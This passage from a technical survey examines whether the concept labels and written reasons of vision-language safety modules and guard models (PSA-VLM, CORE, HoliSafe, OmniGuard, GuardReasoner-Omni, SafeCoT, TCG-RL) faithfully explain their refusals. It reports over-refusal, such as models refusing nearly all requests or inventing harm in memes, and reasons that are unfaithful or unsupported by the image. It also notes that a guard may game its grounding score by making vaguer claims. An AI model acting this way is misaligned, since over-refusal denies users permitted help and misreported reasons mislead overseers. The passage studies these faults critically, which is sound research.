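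It is less clear which part of the readable route helped. Removing the head also removes the predicted label and therefore the warning in the prompt, so the ablation compares a model that is instructed to refuse with one that is not. An obvious control would keep the warnings but shuffle the risk types, so that a nude image triggers the privacy warning. If the score stayed high, the model would be responding to the instruction to refuse, and naming the right risk would matter little.

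### A reason that repeats the label

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks PSA-VLM what kind of scene a picture conveys. The picture shows a woman posing in a room with a couch and a potted plant. The model's stated reason for refusing is that the image "contains serious risks of illegal content, such as pornography and violent content". With its defence off, the model describes the scene as sensual and intimate and mentions no violence. The refusal includes the word "violent" because the warning for "illegal risk" lists pornography and violence together.

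The stated reason describes one real step. The system put that warning, which contained an instruction to refuse, in the prompt. The reason may well be a faithful account of how the label led to the answer, but it doesn't explain how the picture led to the label. Of the six links between an image and the wording of a refusal, the module exposes the category and the rule, but not what the model detected.

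The knee model's decisions are easier to check because its concepts are findings. A radiologist can look for a bone spur and disagree with the model's output. PSA-VLM's "illegal risk" is closer to a verdict. Concepts more like findings would be "unclothed person", "photograph" or "sexual act". With these, a reviewer of the painting could see that the model had mistaken it for a photograph and correct that one error, whereas with PSA-VLM the reviewer can only reject the verdict.

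For pornographic images, Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to score a correct refusal 7 or 8 if it gave no explanation, and 9 or 10 if it also stated why the request was inappropriate and offered "positive guidance". They did not instruct GPT-4 to check whether the stated reason caused the refusal. A model that refused every picture of a person and always gave pornography as the reason could therefore earn top marks on a test set of pornographic images.

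The module's warnings also push the model towards answers that score well under the scoring guide. The level 3 warning requires a reason, and the milder ones instruct the model to guide the user. Some of the head's gain may therefore come from better-worded refusals, but most of it can't, because the scores without the head were below 2, the band for answers that engage with the pornographic content.

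### Separate concepts for the picture and the request

*Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (Jin, Han and Kim, 2026) introduces CORE, a later design that separates concepts about the picture from concepts about the request. CORE is built for continual unlearning, in which requests to delete knowledge arrive one after another. Each request specifies kinds of image-and-question pairs that the model should refuse from then on while it keeps answering everything else. Some of these categories are dangerous, such as grenades, while others, such as bison, are there only to test whether the model can forget on demand.

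For each category, the researchers gave ChatGPT an example picture and request, and asked for 20 short phrases about each. For grenades, the picture phrases include "Pin ring, arched safety bracket" and the request phrases include "Guide to harmful object assembly". CORE scores every phrase against the input. It learns these scores from existing encoders that measure how closely an image or sentence matches a phrase, so nobody has to annotate images by hand, as radiologists did for the knee model. A high score means that the input resembles the phrase, but the phrase may still not be true of it.

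A component called the modulator then takes both lists of scores, predicts which category the pair belongs to, and multiplies the scores for each category *k* by a weight *m*ₖ. This suppresses phrases that belong to other categories. The adjusted scores go to a router, which picks two of 20 small networks called refusers. These alter the image features *x* before the language model receives them:

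*P*(*x*) + β · Σ αⱼ *V*ⱼ(*x*)

Here *P* is the original projector, *V*ⱼ is a refuser, αⱼ is the weight the router gives it, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the input's similarity to earlier deletion requests.

The supplement to *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* shows the benefit of named concepts with two questions about pictures of tanks, one asking for the main subject of the image and the other asking how to make the product shown. Both produce high scores for phrases about military vehicles. The top phrases about the request concern recognising an object for the first question and assembling something hazardous for the second. An auditor can see that the difference is in the request rather than the image, which a single label such as "weapons" would hide.

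After 16 rounds of deletion on a model built from Vicuna-7B, CORE gave the right kind of refusal for 90.67% of the pairs it should refuse and answered 88.02% of those it should answer. The strongest rival method scored 73.03% and 81.76%. In a separate ablation, removing the modulator lowered correct refusals from 86.19% to 71.14%, so weighting the concepts does affect what the model refuses. Removing β reduced the share of harmless questions the model answered from 92.88% to 7.72%, because the refusers were trained only on cases that call for refusal and β, a single number, suppresses them in all other cases.

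The phrases are also less informative than their number suggests. The 20 request phrases for grenades nearly all paraphrase "how to make something dangerous". All the request phrases for the category "communism" concern hurtful remarks, as in "Request for harmful comment suggestions", probably because ChatGPT's one example contained a question like that. Someone reading the log might conclude that the system links communism with insults, when the link may come from a single sampled question.

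The wording of a refusal can also be wrong. When the user asked how to make the tank, CORE declined to explain how to produce "firearms, explosives, or knives". The researchers had trained it on preset refusals for each type of risk and scored its refusals by similarity to those same texts. As with PSA-VLM, the score measures whether the refusal names the right category, not whether the listed concepts caused the refusal. The refusers have no names and work on the full image features, so the concepts determine which intervention is used and how strong it is, but nobody can read the intervention's content.

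### A label beside the refusal

*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual guard module that produces a harm label alongside the model's refusal rather than before it. The module averages the language model's final-layer states for the image into one vector and passes it to a two-layer classifier, which picks one of 18 harm categories or "safe". In the paper's example, the model refuses a request about a picture of a theft, and the module outputs "property crimes" with a probability of 91.9%.

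Lee and colleagues trained the classifier and the VLM together, on image labels and suitable answers. The LLaVA-1.5 version complied with 8.8% of unsafe requests, compared with 79.1% for the original model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trained version wrongly refused 1.3% of harmless requests. Their ablation varies the module's size but doesn't include a version without it, so we can't tell from these figures how much the module contributed beyond the training data.

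Lee and colleagues present the label as a way for the model to justify its refusals. But the module is structured like the side-by-side network that Koh and colleagues distinguish from a bottleneck. The label and the refusal come from the same internal states, and the refusal does not take the label as an input. If an operator changes the label from "property crimes" to "safe", the log changes without affecting the answer. Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to turn the module into a controller that steers the answer.

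GradCAM heatmaps for four pictures offer some evidence about the step that PSA-VLM leaves unexplained. The bright regions fall on an injury, stolen goods, pills and an obscene gesture. Four examples can't establish that the classifier generally relies on such objects, and the maps concern the label, not the refusal.

The module's label explains a refusal least well in cases of joint risk, where a harmless picture becomes risky in combination with the text. The LLaVA version refused 87.9% of these requests, but the module classifies only the picture, so its correct output is always "safe". A user would get a refusal with an accurate label that doesn't explain it.

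## Does the decision really depend on the named concepts?

A concept label can be correct without explaining the decision that follows it. The input may influence the decision through a side path that bypasses the named concepts. A concept's numerical score may also carry extra information, a problem researchers call leakage. In either case, the log looks the same as it would if the labels had determined the decision.

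### The side path in PSA-VLM

Liu and colleagues write that in PSA-VLM "only aligned, concept-driven representations influence the VLM's decision-making". Their equations describe something looser. The ordinary projector and the safety projector both take the output of the image encoder, *h*ₒ:

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ₒ) and *h*ₛ = *g*(*h*ₒ)

Here *h*ᵢ stands for the ordinary image features and *h*ₛ for the safety features. The safety head uses only *h*ₛ, so the ordinary features must go to the language model, unless the system computes them without using them. The last step of the published algorithm fits this, because it gives the language model the original image and text along with the safety embeddings.

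This interpretation is based on the equations and the algorithm; Liu and colleagues do not state it. Their paper mentions "combined features" that serve as the language model's input, which could refer to either set. Even if the phrase refers to the safety features, the language model still receives thousands of unnamed numbers as well as the label. The caption of their architecture diagram describes integrating safety features into the model's decisions, which is compatible with adding them to the ordinary features.

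The test scores support the same reading. Six risk types at three levels, plus "clean", make 19 possible outcomes, which can carry at most 4.2 bits of information about a picture, too little to answer general questions about images. Yet after the first training stage, with the language model still frozen, PSA-VLM scored 66.8 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, compared with 64.3 for the original LLaVA.

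A side path may exist without causing many refusals. In the ablation described earlier, PSA-VLM handled pornographic images badly without the safety head, so its safe behaviour on those images probably depends mostly on the route through the label. On RTVLM, removing both the head and the safety tokens lowered the score by less than one point out of 10, so most of the safe behaviour on that test did not need a label. A more direct test would set every label to "clean" and count the refusals that remain.

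### Keeping named concepts out of the unlabelled channel

A VLM needs some side path, because people ask it about things that no safety taxonomy names. A more modest aim is to keep information about the named concepts out of that path. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) tried this for text-only models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*.

Sun and colleagues' model has a layer with one neuron per concept and, beside it, an unlabelled layer. A final linear layer combines the two to choose the next token. This final layer could learn to rely on the unlabelled neurons and ignore the named ones. To prevent this, they used adversarial training. They trained a simple classifier to detect the concepts from the unlabelled layer, while training that layer to prevent the classifier from detecting them. They discarded the classifier after training.

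They then tested whether the concept neurons controlled the output by setting one neuron to 100 and the others to 0 and letting the model write without a prompt. A separate classifier judged whether the text matched the chosen concept. The table compares how often it matched with how often the neurons correctly identified the concept in existing text.

| Dataset | Concepts | Correct identification, without / with adversarial training | Successful control, without / with adversarial training |
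|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 0.968 / 0.964 | 0.57 / 0.82 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 0.983 / 0.986 | 0.69 / 0.95 |
| AGnews (news) | 4 | 0.942 / 0.944 | 0.52 / 0.85 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia topics) | 14 | 0.993 / 0.992 | 0.21 / 0.76 |

Without adversarial training, the DBpedia neurons identified the topic of a text 99.3% of the time, but raising a neuron's activation produced text on its topic only 21% of the time. Checking only how well the neurons identified topics would not have distinguished this version from the one with adversarial training.

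The remedy has limits. The unlabelled layer may still hold concept information that the linear classifier couldn't detect. Setting a neuron to 100 is also a much cruder change than correcting one entry in a log.

Sun and colleagues also built a small chatbot with four named neurons. Two detect whether a query is benign or harmful, and two make the reply benign or toxic. The chatbot detected toxic queries with 99.96% accuracy and followed changes to the reply neurons 91.37% of the time. But users adjust the reply neurons, not the detection neurons, so a record of what the chatbot detected would not by itself explain its reply.

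Applying the method to PSA-VLM would mean removing any information about the type of risk from the ordinary image features. The label would then be the language model's only source of information about nudity. The model could hardly describe a painting of a nude, because the label "illegal risk" contains none of the details a description needs.

### How a score can carry a watermark

Leakage is harder to spot because it happens within the concept score, without a second route. Suppose a bottleneck has a single concept, "unclothed person", and a second network uses its score to decide whether to refuse. In the training pictures, pornography carries a website's watermark and paintings don't. Both show an unclothed person, so both should get a high score. The designers train the system to get both its labels and its decisions right, and it can do this by giving 0.97 to nudes with the watermark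 and 0.91 to nudes without it. The second network then refuses anything above 0.94, which separates the pictures by their watermark.

An auditor would find "unclothed person" correctly recorded in both log entries. But the watermark, which the log doesn't mention, determines whether the system refuses or answers.

It also means that a reviewer can make a right decision wrong by entering a true fact. The user's painting scores 0.91, and the system rightly answers. A reviewer then confirms that the figure is unclothed by setting the value to 1. Because 1 is above 0.94, the system now wrongly refuses.

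### Defining and measuring leakage

The formal definitions use mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a score reveals about the correct decision with what the true concept reveals:

leakage of concept *i* = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

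where *ĉ*ᵢ is the model's score, *c*ᵢ is the true concept, *y* is the correct decision and *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about *y* at the start. Take a set of nudes, half of them pornographic and half of them paintings. The true concept is "yes" for every picture, so it reveals nothing about which ones to refuse. If the watermark separates the two halves perfectly, the score reveals everything, and the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

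Parisini and colleagues propose a second measure, which detects leakage between concepts. For example, it would detect if the score for "unclothed person" also contained information about whether the system took the picture for a photograph, beyond what any real connection between the two concepts would explain.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, set a stricter condition. For each concept *j*, with *z*ⱼ as the part of the model assigned to it and *x* as the input, they require:

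*I*(*z*ⱼ; *x* | *c*ⱼ) = 0

Once we know the true concept, the model's representation of it should give us no further information about the picture. A trace of the watermark would break this rule even if it didn't affect the decision. Standard training doesn't enforce the rule, because it requires only that each part predict its concept. As Almudévar and colleagues point out, a part could encode the whole picture and still meet that requirement.

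In one experiment, models had to name the shape of an object using concepts for other properties, which barely help. The ordinary bottleneck model got every concept right and named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time. The strictest version of the proposed model, which removes information beyond the concepts, did so 24.9% of the time. The ordinary model's correct concept labels therefore explained hardly any of its success at naming shapes.

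A rougher measure needs only two accuracy figures:

surplus = max(model accuracy − best accuracy attainable from the true concepts, 0)

A tester can estimate the best accuracy the true concepts allow by training a separate classifier on concepts that people have labelled. If that accuracy is 80% and the model reaches 92%, the surplus of 0.12 must come from something other than the concepts, but the measure doesn't distinguish leakage from a side path. In the shape experiment, the surplus was about 0.75, assuming that 24.9% is close to the best accuracy the concepts allow.

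A surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage. If the true concepts already allow 100% accuracy, the model can't exceed it, however much its scores leak. Parisini and colleagues found such a case by comparing pairs of models that looked almost identical on ordinary tests. They gave each model the true value of every concept and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a separate classifier trained on those values.

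| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Scores from 0 to 1 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Unbounded scores | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | More training weight on concepts | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Less training weight on concepts | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | More training weight on concepts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
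| 3dshapes | Less training weight on concepts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes models had perfect concept and task accuracy and zero surplus. But when the researchers replaced the second model's scores with the true concepts, its accuracy fell to about 33%. The model had depended on its exact scores, including whatever information they carried besides the concepts. Because these were simple artificial datasets, we can infer little about a safety module from the size of the drop. Still, accurate labels and decisions can't rule out this kind of dependence. Parisini and colleagues add that a model may respond well to corrections and still leak.

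### Remedies and their price

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four causes:

- too little training weight on getting the concepts right;
- scores that can express more than the labels do, such as an unbounded number for a yes-or-no concept;
- a final classifier too simple for the task;
- a list of concepts that leaves out something the task requires.

Putting more weight on the concepts reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight made the models worse at the task. When part of the concept list was missing, leakage was higher in 14 of the 15 kinds of model compared.

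The bluntest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train the second network on true concept labels. Rounding removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but the module must then treat the painting and the pornographic photograph alike, because "unclothed person" is true of both.

Almudévar and colleagues instead add a training penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. On photographs of birds, the strictest setting lowered their measure of leaked information about unnamed attributes from 3.8% to 2.4%, but also lowered accuracy at naming the species from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, leaked information fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lost accuracy as a defect, since it came from information outside the concepts.

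The safety systems described earlier differ in how exposed they are. PSA-VLM looks up a ready-made warning, so scores of 0.91 and 0.97 have the same effect on the prompt if they select the same category and level. Its main weakness is the side path. CORE, the system that deletes knowledge on request, is more exposed because it uses the exact phrase scores to choose how to refuse. Parisini and colleagues warn that such similarity scores can carry extra information about the task.

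### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its concepts leave out scales, and real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A model confined to such a list will be inaccurate, and people won't use it. The designer therefore has to let the missing information through without spoiling the named concepts. The defence also covers side paths, which Espinosa Zarlenga counts as a form of leakage.

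On this account, leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the unlabelled part of the representation holds all the task-relevant information in the input that the concepts don't capture. Localisation means that a concept's contribution to the task stays in the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting that concept. In the watermark example, localisation would keep information about the watermark out of the "unclothed person" score and in a separate channel, so correcting the score would not change that information.

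To encourage this, the designer has the model predict a second time during training, with the true concepts filled in, and penalises errors in that prediction too. The model therefore learns to use corrected concepts together with the unlabelled information.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model used the extra training step and had 500 unlabelled neurons beside the concepts. The other had no unlabelled neurons, and its second network learned only from true concepts.

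| | With unlabelled channel | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Quality of concept predictions (area under the curve) | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The model with the channel also improved more when the researcher corrected its concepts. Its final layer seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as the non-leaky model's. For each species, an average of 4.31 of its five largest weights were on the same concepts as the non-leaky model's five largest. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the extra training step, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the model with the channel should not count as interpretable if the non-leaky model does.

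These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but they are weaker evidence that the labels explain the decisions. Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, so the overlap does not show how much the unlabelled neurons contributed. The accuracy figures suggest that these neurons contributed a lot, since for at least a quarter of the photographs the model with the channel was right and the one without it was wrong.

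Espinosa Zarlenga replies to this kind of objection that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But an incomplete list can fully explain why a model that sees only that list gave its answer, even a wrong one, although it can't explain why a bird belongs to its species. A safety log needs to explain the model's answer, because a user who contests a refusal wants to know what the system acted on.

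### Correcting some concepts and not others

A reviewer seldom checks every concept, and correcting only some of them can turn a right decision into a wrong one, even without leakage. Suppose a module has two concepts, "unclothed" and "photograph", and refuses when both are present. It mistakes a painting of a nude for a photograph of a clothed person, so it allows the request, which is the right decision. If the reviewer corrects only "clothed" to "unclothed", the module now has an unclothed person in a photograph, and it refuses. It allows the request again only when the reviewer also corrects "photograph".

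Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study how often such corrections do damage on average. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. For a set *S* of corrected concepts, they define the harm as

η(*S*) = *R*(*S*) − *R*(∅)

where *R*(*S*) is the model's average error score after the corrections and *R*(∅) is its score before any. A positive value means that the true information made the model worse.

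They prove that correcting the concepts can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and the departure from sufficiency is as small as one likes. The proof relies on the unlabelled channel staying fixed while the concept changes. If the final network has learned to combine that channel with the model's usual mistakes, a correct concept gives it a combination it handles badly. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that sufficiency and localisation alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because these also depend on the final network.

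In their main experiment, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 lists of 50 concepts from the 312 labelled in a set of bird photographs. They trained three models on each list and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the model at any point performed worse than it had before the first correction.

Extra training with all the true concepts filled in, as in the defence of leakage, made full correction safe on average, but 91.2% of the sequences of corrections still passed through a harmful stage. Adding a second penalty, for any increase in the model's error after one further correction, lowered the share of harmful sequences to 51.4%. Accuracy on species hardly changed, going from 78.2% to 78.1%.

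The percentages make the damage sound worse than it was, because a sequence counts as harmful if it increases average error by any amount. The average worst increase was 0.0054 without the second penalty and 0.0004 with it. More important for a safety module, corrections made the model worse more often when the list left out more information about the species. The experiment made corrections in random order, whereas a reviewer would start with the most suspicious label, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may differ in that case.

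### What this means for a list of six categories

PSA-VLM's six risk types are incomplete. None covers physical danger, such as running on ice, and they omit important distinctions within a category, such as whether an image is a painting or a photograph. Liu and colleagues found that the system classified pictures of computer code, arithmetic and text for translation as "illegal risk". That category includes jailbreak attempts, so the classifier may have learned to associate it with printed text. On translation questions, PSA-VLM scored 0 out of 200 until the researchers loosened its filter.

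A list of image categories is not enough to judge joint risks, even if every label is correct. In the earlier robot example, putting a phone on a hot hob is dangerous, but photographing the hob or putting the phone on a table is safe. A module whose only concept is "hot surface" can decide at most three of the four combinations correctly, because the label is the same for both requests about the hob. A module that gets all four right therefore has a surplus of 0.25.

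That surplus is desirable because it comes from reading the instruction, but it means the label doesn't explain the decision. If the designer adds the concept "puts an object down", the true concepts allow 100% accuracy and the surplus disappears. The module is no more accurate than before, but its labels can now explain its decisions.

Espinosa Zarlenga is therefore right that a safety module confined to six categories would miss risks or refuse too much. In this defence, however, Espinosa Zarlenga deliberately leaves aside the worry that a model may use the unlabelled information as a shortcut, relying on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer. A shortcut makes a bird classifier somewhat less accurate, but it could make a safety module refuse people's pictures because of a watermark or the colour of their skin and log the reason as "illegal risk".

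A designer who keeps an unlabelled channel should at least report when that channel affects a decision. The system could rerun each refusal with all its labels set to "clean". If it still refuses, the log should record "cause outside the listed categories" instead of the nearest label. A cluster of such entries would also show the designer which concept to add next. If the system no longer refuses, at least one label was needed for the refusal, though the unlabelled channel may have been needed as well.

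## Can the written reasons of guard models be trusted?

When a log entry reads "cause outside the listed categories", a reviewer can see that the labels failed, but not what the system responded to. A written reason could fill this gap because it can mention causes that nobody listed in advance, such as a watermark or the combination of ice and running. Some recent guard models therefore write a reason with every verdict. The reason can be ungrounded, meaning that it describes the picture or text incorrectly, or unfaithful, meaning that something else produced the verdict.

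### How a guard learns to write reasons

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for text, images, video and audio. Given an input and a set of policy guidelines, the guard returns a verdict, the categories the input violates, and a written critique that explains the verdict. One of the paper's examples of a joint risk is a picture of a person on a rooftop with the text "I want to fly". A critique can explain that the two together suggest suicide.

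The researchers began with more than 210,000 examples that already had correct verdicts. To obtain the critiques, they gave each example, together with its verdict and categories, to an existing model that served as a teacher, and had it write an explanation. OmniGuard then learned to reproduce all three parts by minimising a sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*(verdict) + *L*(categories) + *L*(critique)

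The last term measures how poorly the guard predicts the teacher's text, word by word. If that text mentions a knife where the picture shows a phone, the guard gets a lower loss by predicting "knife". No term compares the critique with the picture. The teacher also received the verdict in advance and only had to argue for it.

Zhu and colleagues call OmniGuard's critique an "explicit intermediate representation" of the decision process. But they list the verdict first and the critique last. If the model generates them in that order, the critique can't have influenced the verdict, because a language model generates each word from only the words before it.

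Training on critiques slightly improved the verdicts, as measured by F1, which combines the share of unsafe items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On images, a version trained on verdicts alone scored 74.0, compared with 75.2 for the version that also learned to write critiques. The gains for text, video and audio were between 1.5 and 2.1 points. Learning to explain may teach a model something about safety, but that doesn't mean any particular explanation caused the verdict beside it. LlavaGuard, an earlier guard for images, outscored the larger OmniGuard by 79.6 to 73.5 on LlavaGuard's own test set, but these scores also don't measure whether the guards' reasons were true.

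The guard in *GuardReasoner-Omni* writes numbered reasoning steps before giving one verdict on the user's request and another on the assistant's answer, so the steps can at least affect the verdicts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the guard on 181,000 examples. A teacher model wrote the reasons for these examples after receiving the correct verdicts, with an instruction not to mention that it had them. A judge model then checked, among other things, that each reason was true to the input, and the teacher revised any that failed. Only a model carried out this check, and only on the training examples.

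The check disappears in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the guard produces its own outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An output in the wrong format scores zero. Otherwise the score is

*R* = *R*(verdicts) − *R*(length)

Each correct verdict earns half a point. The length penalty applies only when both verdicts are correct and the output runs past 250 tokens:

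*R*(length) = 0.4 × tanh((*L* − 250) / 250)

where *L* is the number of tokens. Suppose one output takes 200 tokens, describes a phone as a knife, and gets both verdicts right. It scores 1. Another also gets both right and contains nothing false, but takes 500 tokens. It scores about 0.70. A true reason followed by two wrong verdicts scores 0.

The penalty shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs from an average of 280 tokens to 177. F1 hardly changed compared with the same training without the penalty, rising from 86.05 to 86.39 on requests and falling from 73.05 to 72.85 on answers. More than a third of the text was evidently unnecessary for the verdicts, at least once the model had been trained to write less.

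A guard's written reason can describe the input accurately and still misinterpret it, as one of the paper's own case studies shows. A user asks which religions are "wrong" based on a shirt with the slogan "I am going to hell in every religion". The guard quotes the slogan, then attributes "extreme religious condemnation" and a "hateful sentiment" to it. Most people would read the slogan as a joke about the wearer. It may still be right to refuse the request, but the shirt is a poor reason to do so.

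### Reasons written without looking at the picture

In *SAFECOT*, an extreme case, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained VLMs to write a short reason before refusing. In one variant, the reasons came from templates such as "This content violates {risk_category}, so I cannot assist". For each unsafe training example, they took the category from the dataset and picked one of its templates at random, so the wording did not depend on the image or the question.

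The models were tested on 300 neutral questions, each paired once with a safe image and once with an unsafe one. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 Vision. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

| Training | Unsafe pairs refused | Safe pairs answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 98.7% | 55.5% |
| Refusals without reasons | 99.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
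| Refusals with template reasons | 51.7% | 67.0% | 59.4% |
| Refusals with reasons written for the image | 66.3% | 74.5% | 70.4% |

Without reasons, the trained model refused nearly everything. Template reasons made it more selective, even though they contained no evidence from the picture. One likely explanation is that the model had to predict the category to complete the template, and the category depends on the input. If so, the template reason is a concept label written as a sentence.

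Training on reasons written for the particular image improved refusals further, but the size of the benefit depends on the method of counting refusals. For unsafe pairs in the last row, Ma and colleagues found a refusal rate of 66.3% when they asked a language model to identify refusals, but only 35.0% when they searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Better refusals after training on reasons are weak evidence about the reasons themselves, since even stock sentences produced some improvement.

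### How often are the reasons false?

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) measured how often the reasons safety guards give contain claims that the picture doesn't support. It tested plain prompting and eight other methods for getting a VLM to judge and explain, using five VLMs from the Qwen family. The VLMs judged memes from four collections: Harm-C (COVID-19), Harm-P (US politics), MAMI (misogyny) and PrideMM (the LGBTQ+ Pride movement). The study didn't test OmniGuard or GuardReasoner-Omni, so the rates may not hold for them.

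The measurement removes the verdict from the guard's output and works on the rest. A language model separates descriptions from judgements and splits the descriptions into single claims. A VLM then compares each claim with the meme and answers yes or no. The score for a reason is

visual evidence score = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a guard describes the painting of a nude as "a photograph of an unclothed woman on a red sofa". This description makes five claims: there is a woman, she is unclothed, she is on a sofa, the sofa is red, and the picture is a photograph. The first four are true, so the score is 0.8, but the decision depends on the fifth, which is false.

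With plain prompting, an average of 19% to 27% of the claims in each reason by Qwen2.5-VL-7B were unsupported, depending on the collection. The 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse on all four collections, at 19% to 31%. Across all combinations of model, method and collection, the average share of unsupported claims ranged from 12.6% to 48.6% before any training against false claims. The model that checked the claims belongs to the same family as the guards, so it may miss mistakes that it would make itself. It may also reject some true claims.

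When verdicts became more accurate, the written reasons were often less well supported. The U-CoT+ method turns a meme into a written description and then reasons from it. On COVID-19 memes, it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.5% to 72.6%, but the share of supported claims in the model's reasons fell from 69.1% to 59.1%. A team that chose its guard by accuracy alone would have picked the version that logs a larger share of unsupported claims.

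Most mistakes concerned details such as colours, counts and relations between things, and claims about these failed more often than claims about which things were present. Letting the guard inspect the picture more closely didn't reliably help. With DyFo, a method that lets the model decide when to crop or rotate the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used a tool on only 21.2% of the political memes. It zoomed in on 11.9%, even though any crop smaller than 85% of the picture counted. Qwen3-VL-32B zoomed in on 40.5% of the misogyny memes, yet its share of supported claims there was lower with DyFo (80.8%) than with plain prompting (85.5%).

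### True descriptions with the wrong conclusion

A guard can describe a meme accurately and still misjudge why it is harmful, as with the slogan on the shirt. Wang and colleagues call this safety attribution hallucination and divide it into three errors:

- over-flagging, in which the guard calls a harmless meme harmful and invents a harm;
- under-flagging, in which it explains away a real harm;
- mis-attribution, in which it correctly calls a meme harmful but names the wrong target, type of harm or stance.

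They measured these errors only on reasons that had passed the visual check. A language model checked each reason without access to the meme and treated every description in it as true. For over-flagging, they told it to record an error only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful interpretation. This test is much narrower than the paper's formula, which would count nearly every false alarm, so the reported rates are probably conservative.

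Mis-attribution is the most serious of the three for an auditor, because the verdict is correct and nothing prompts a second look. On PrideMM, three newer Qwen models with plain prompting got the meme's stance wrong in 33% to 45% of the cases they had correctly called harmful. On political memes, they got the target wrong in 20% to 36% of such cases. These figures treat the annotators' labels as correct, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may not suit every community.

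They also conclude that guard models invent harm more often than they overlook it. Their additional results support this for COVID-19 and political memes but not for misogyny, where the same three models explained away real harm more often than they invented harm.

### Rewarding true reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward that includes the truth of the reason. They call the method TCG-RL. For each output *τ* on question *q*, the reward is a weighted sum of scores for format, verdict and grounding, plus a bonus based on a comparison:

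Δ = (share of supported claims in *τ*) − (share in a reference reason for *q*)

The original model produces the reference without using image tools. The output gains a fixed bonus if Δ is clearly positive and loses the same amount if Δ is clearly negative. This is meant to reward zooming and cropping only when they make the reason more accurate.

Each cell in the table gives verdict accuracy, then the share of supported claims, both in per cent. GRPO is the standard form of the reinforcement learning that GuardReasoner-Omni also uses. Thyme is an existing method that trains a model to use image tools.

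| Method | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 66.4 / 73.3 | 56.9 / 76.4 | 71.4 / 81.4 | 60.2 / 75.7 |
| GRPO | 74.0 / 71.2 | 61.4 / 74.8 | 76.6 / 79.9 | 69.6 / 75.6 |
| Thyme | 78.9 / 71.4 | 65.1 / 76.2 | 78.3 / 80.7 | 74.6 / 77.5 |
| TCG-RL without the bonus | 74.8 / 81.9 | 64.5 / 88.1 | 78.2 / 90.0 | 71.8 / 86.7 |
| TCG-RL | 78.0 / 94.5 | 65.3 / 97.0 | 77.3 / 97.8 | 76.8 / 95.8 |

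Standard GRPO raised accuracy by four to nine points on all four collections but slightly lowered the share of supported claims on each, as we would expect if rewarding correct verdicts does nothing to improve the reasons. TCG-RL brought the share above 94% with little or no loss of accuracy, so accurate verdicts do not require false reasons.

The size of the gain should be treated with some caution because the score that measured success was also part of the reward, so the guard may have learned what this particular checker accepts. The score is also a proportion, which a guard can raise by claiming less. The paper's example suggests that this happened at least once. A meme about the coronavirus shows a man holding a bottle of bleach, with the captions "Sir...it's time for your medicine" and "I hear it kills the virus". Thyme described the bleach as cough drops and classified the meme as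 "not harmful". TCG-RL classified it correctly, but its reason mentions only "a product", so a reviewer reading that reason would not learn that the meme recommends drinking bleach. As written, the formula also gives the bonus for any improvement over the reference, whether or not the guard used a tool, so a vaguer reason could earn it too.

The researchers say their score measures faithfulness, meaning faithfulness to the image. None of these experiments tested whether a reason produced the verdict.

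### Three tests of faithfulness

The bleach meme can show how such tests would work on a guard.

In the first test, a tester runs the guard on each meme with and without a cue that has nothing to do with safety, such as a red border. If the border changes some verdicts from "harmless" to "harmful", the tester checks whether the written reasons for those verdicts mention it. A reason that cites only the captions leaves out the border, which changed the verdict. The blank-picture experiment described earlier completed only half of this test, because nobody checked whether the refusals mentioned the image.

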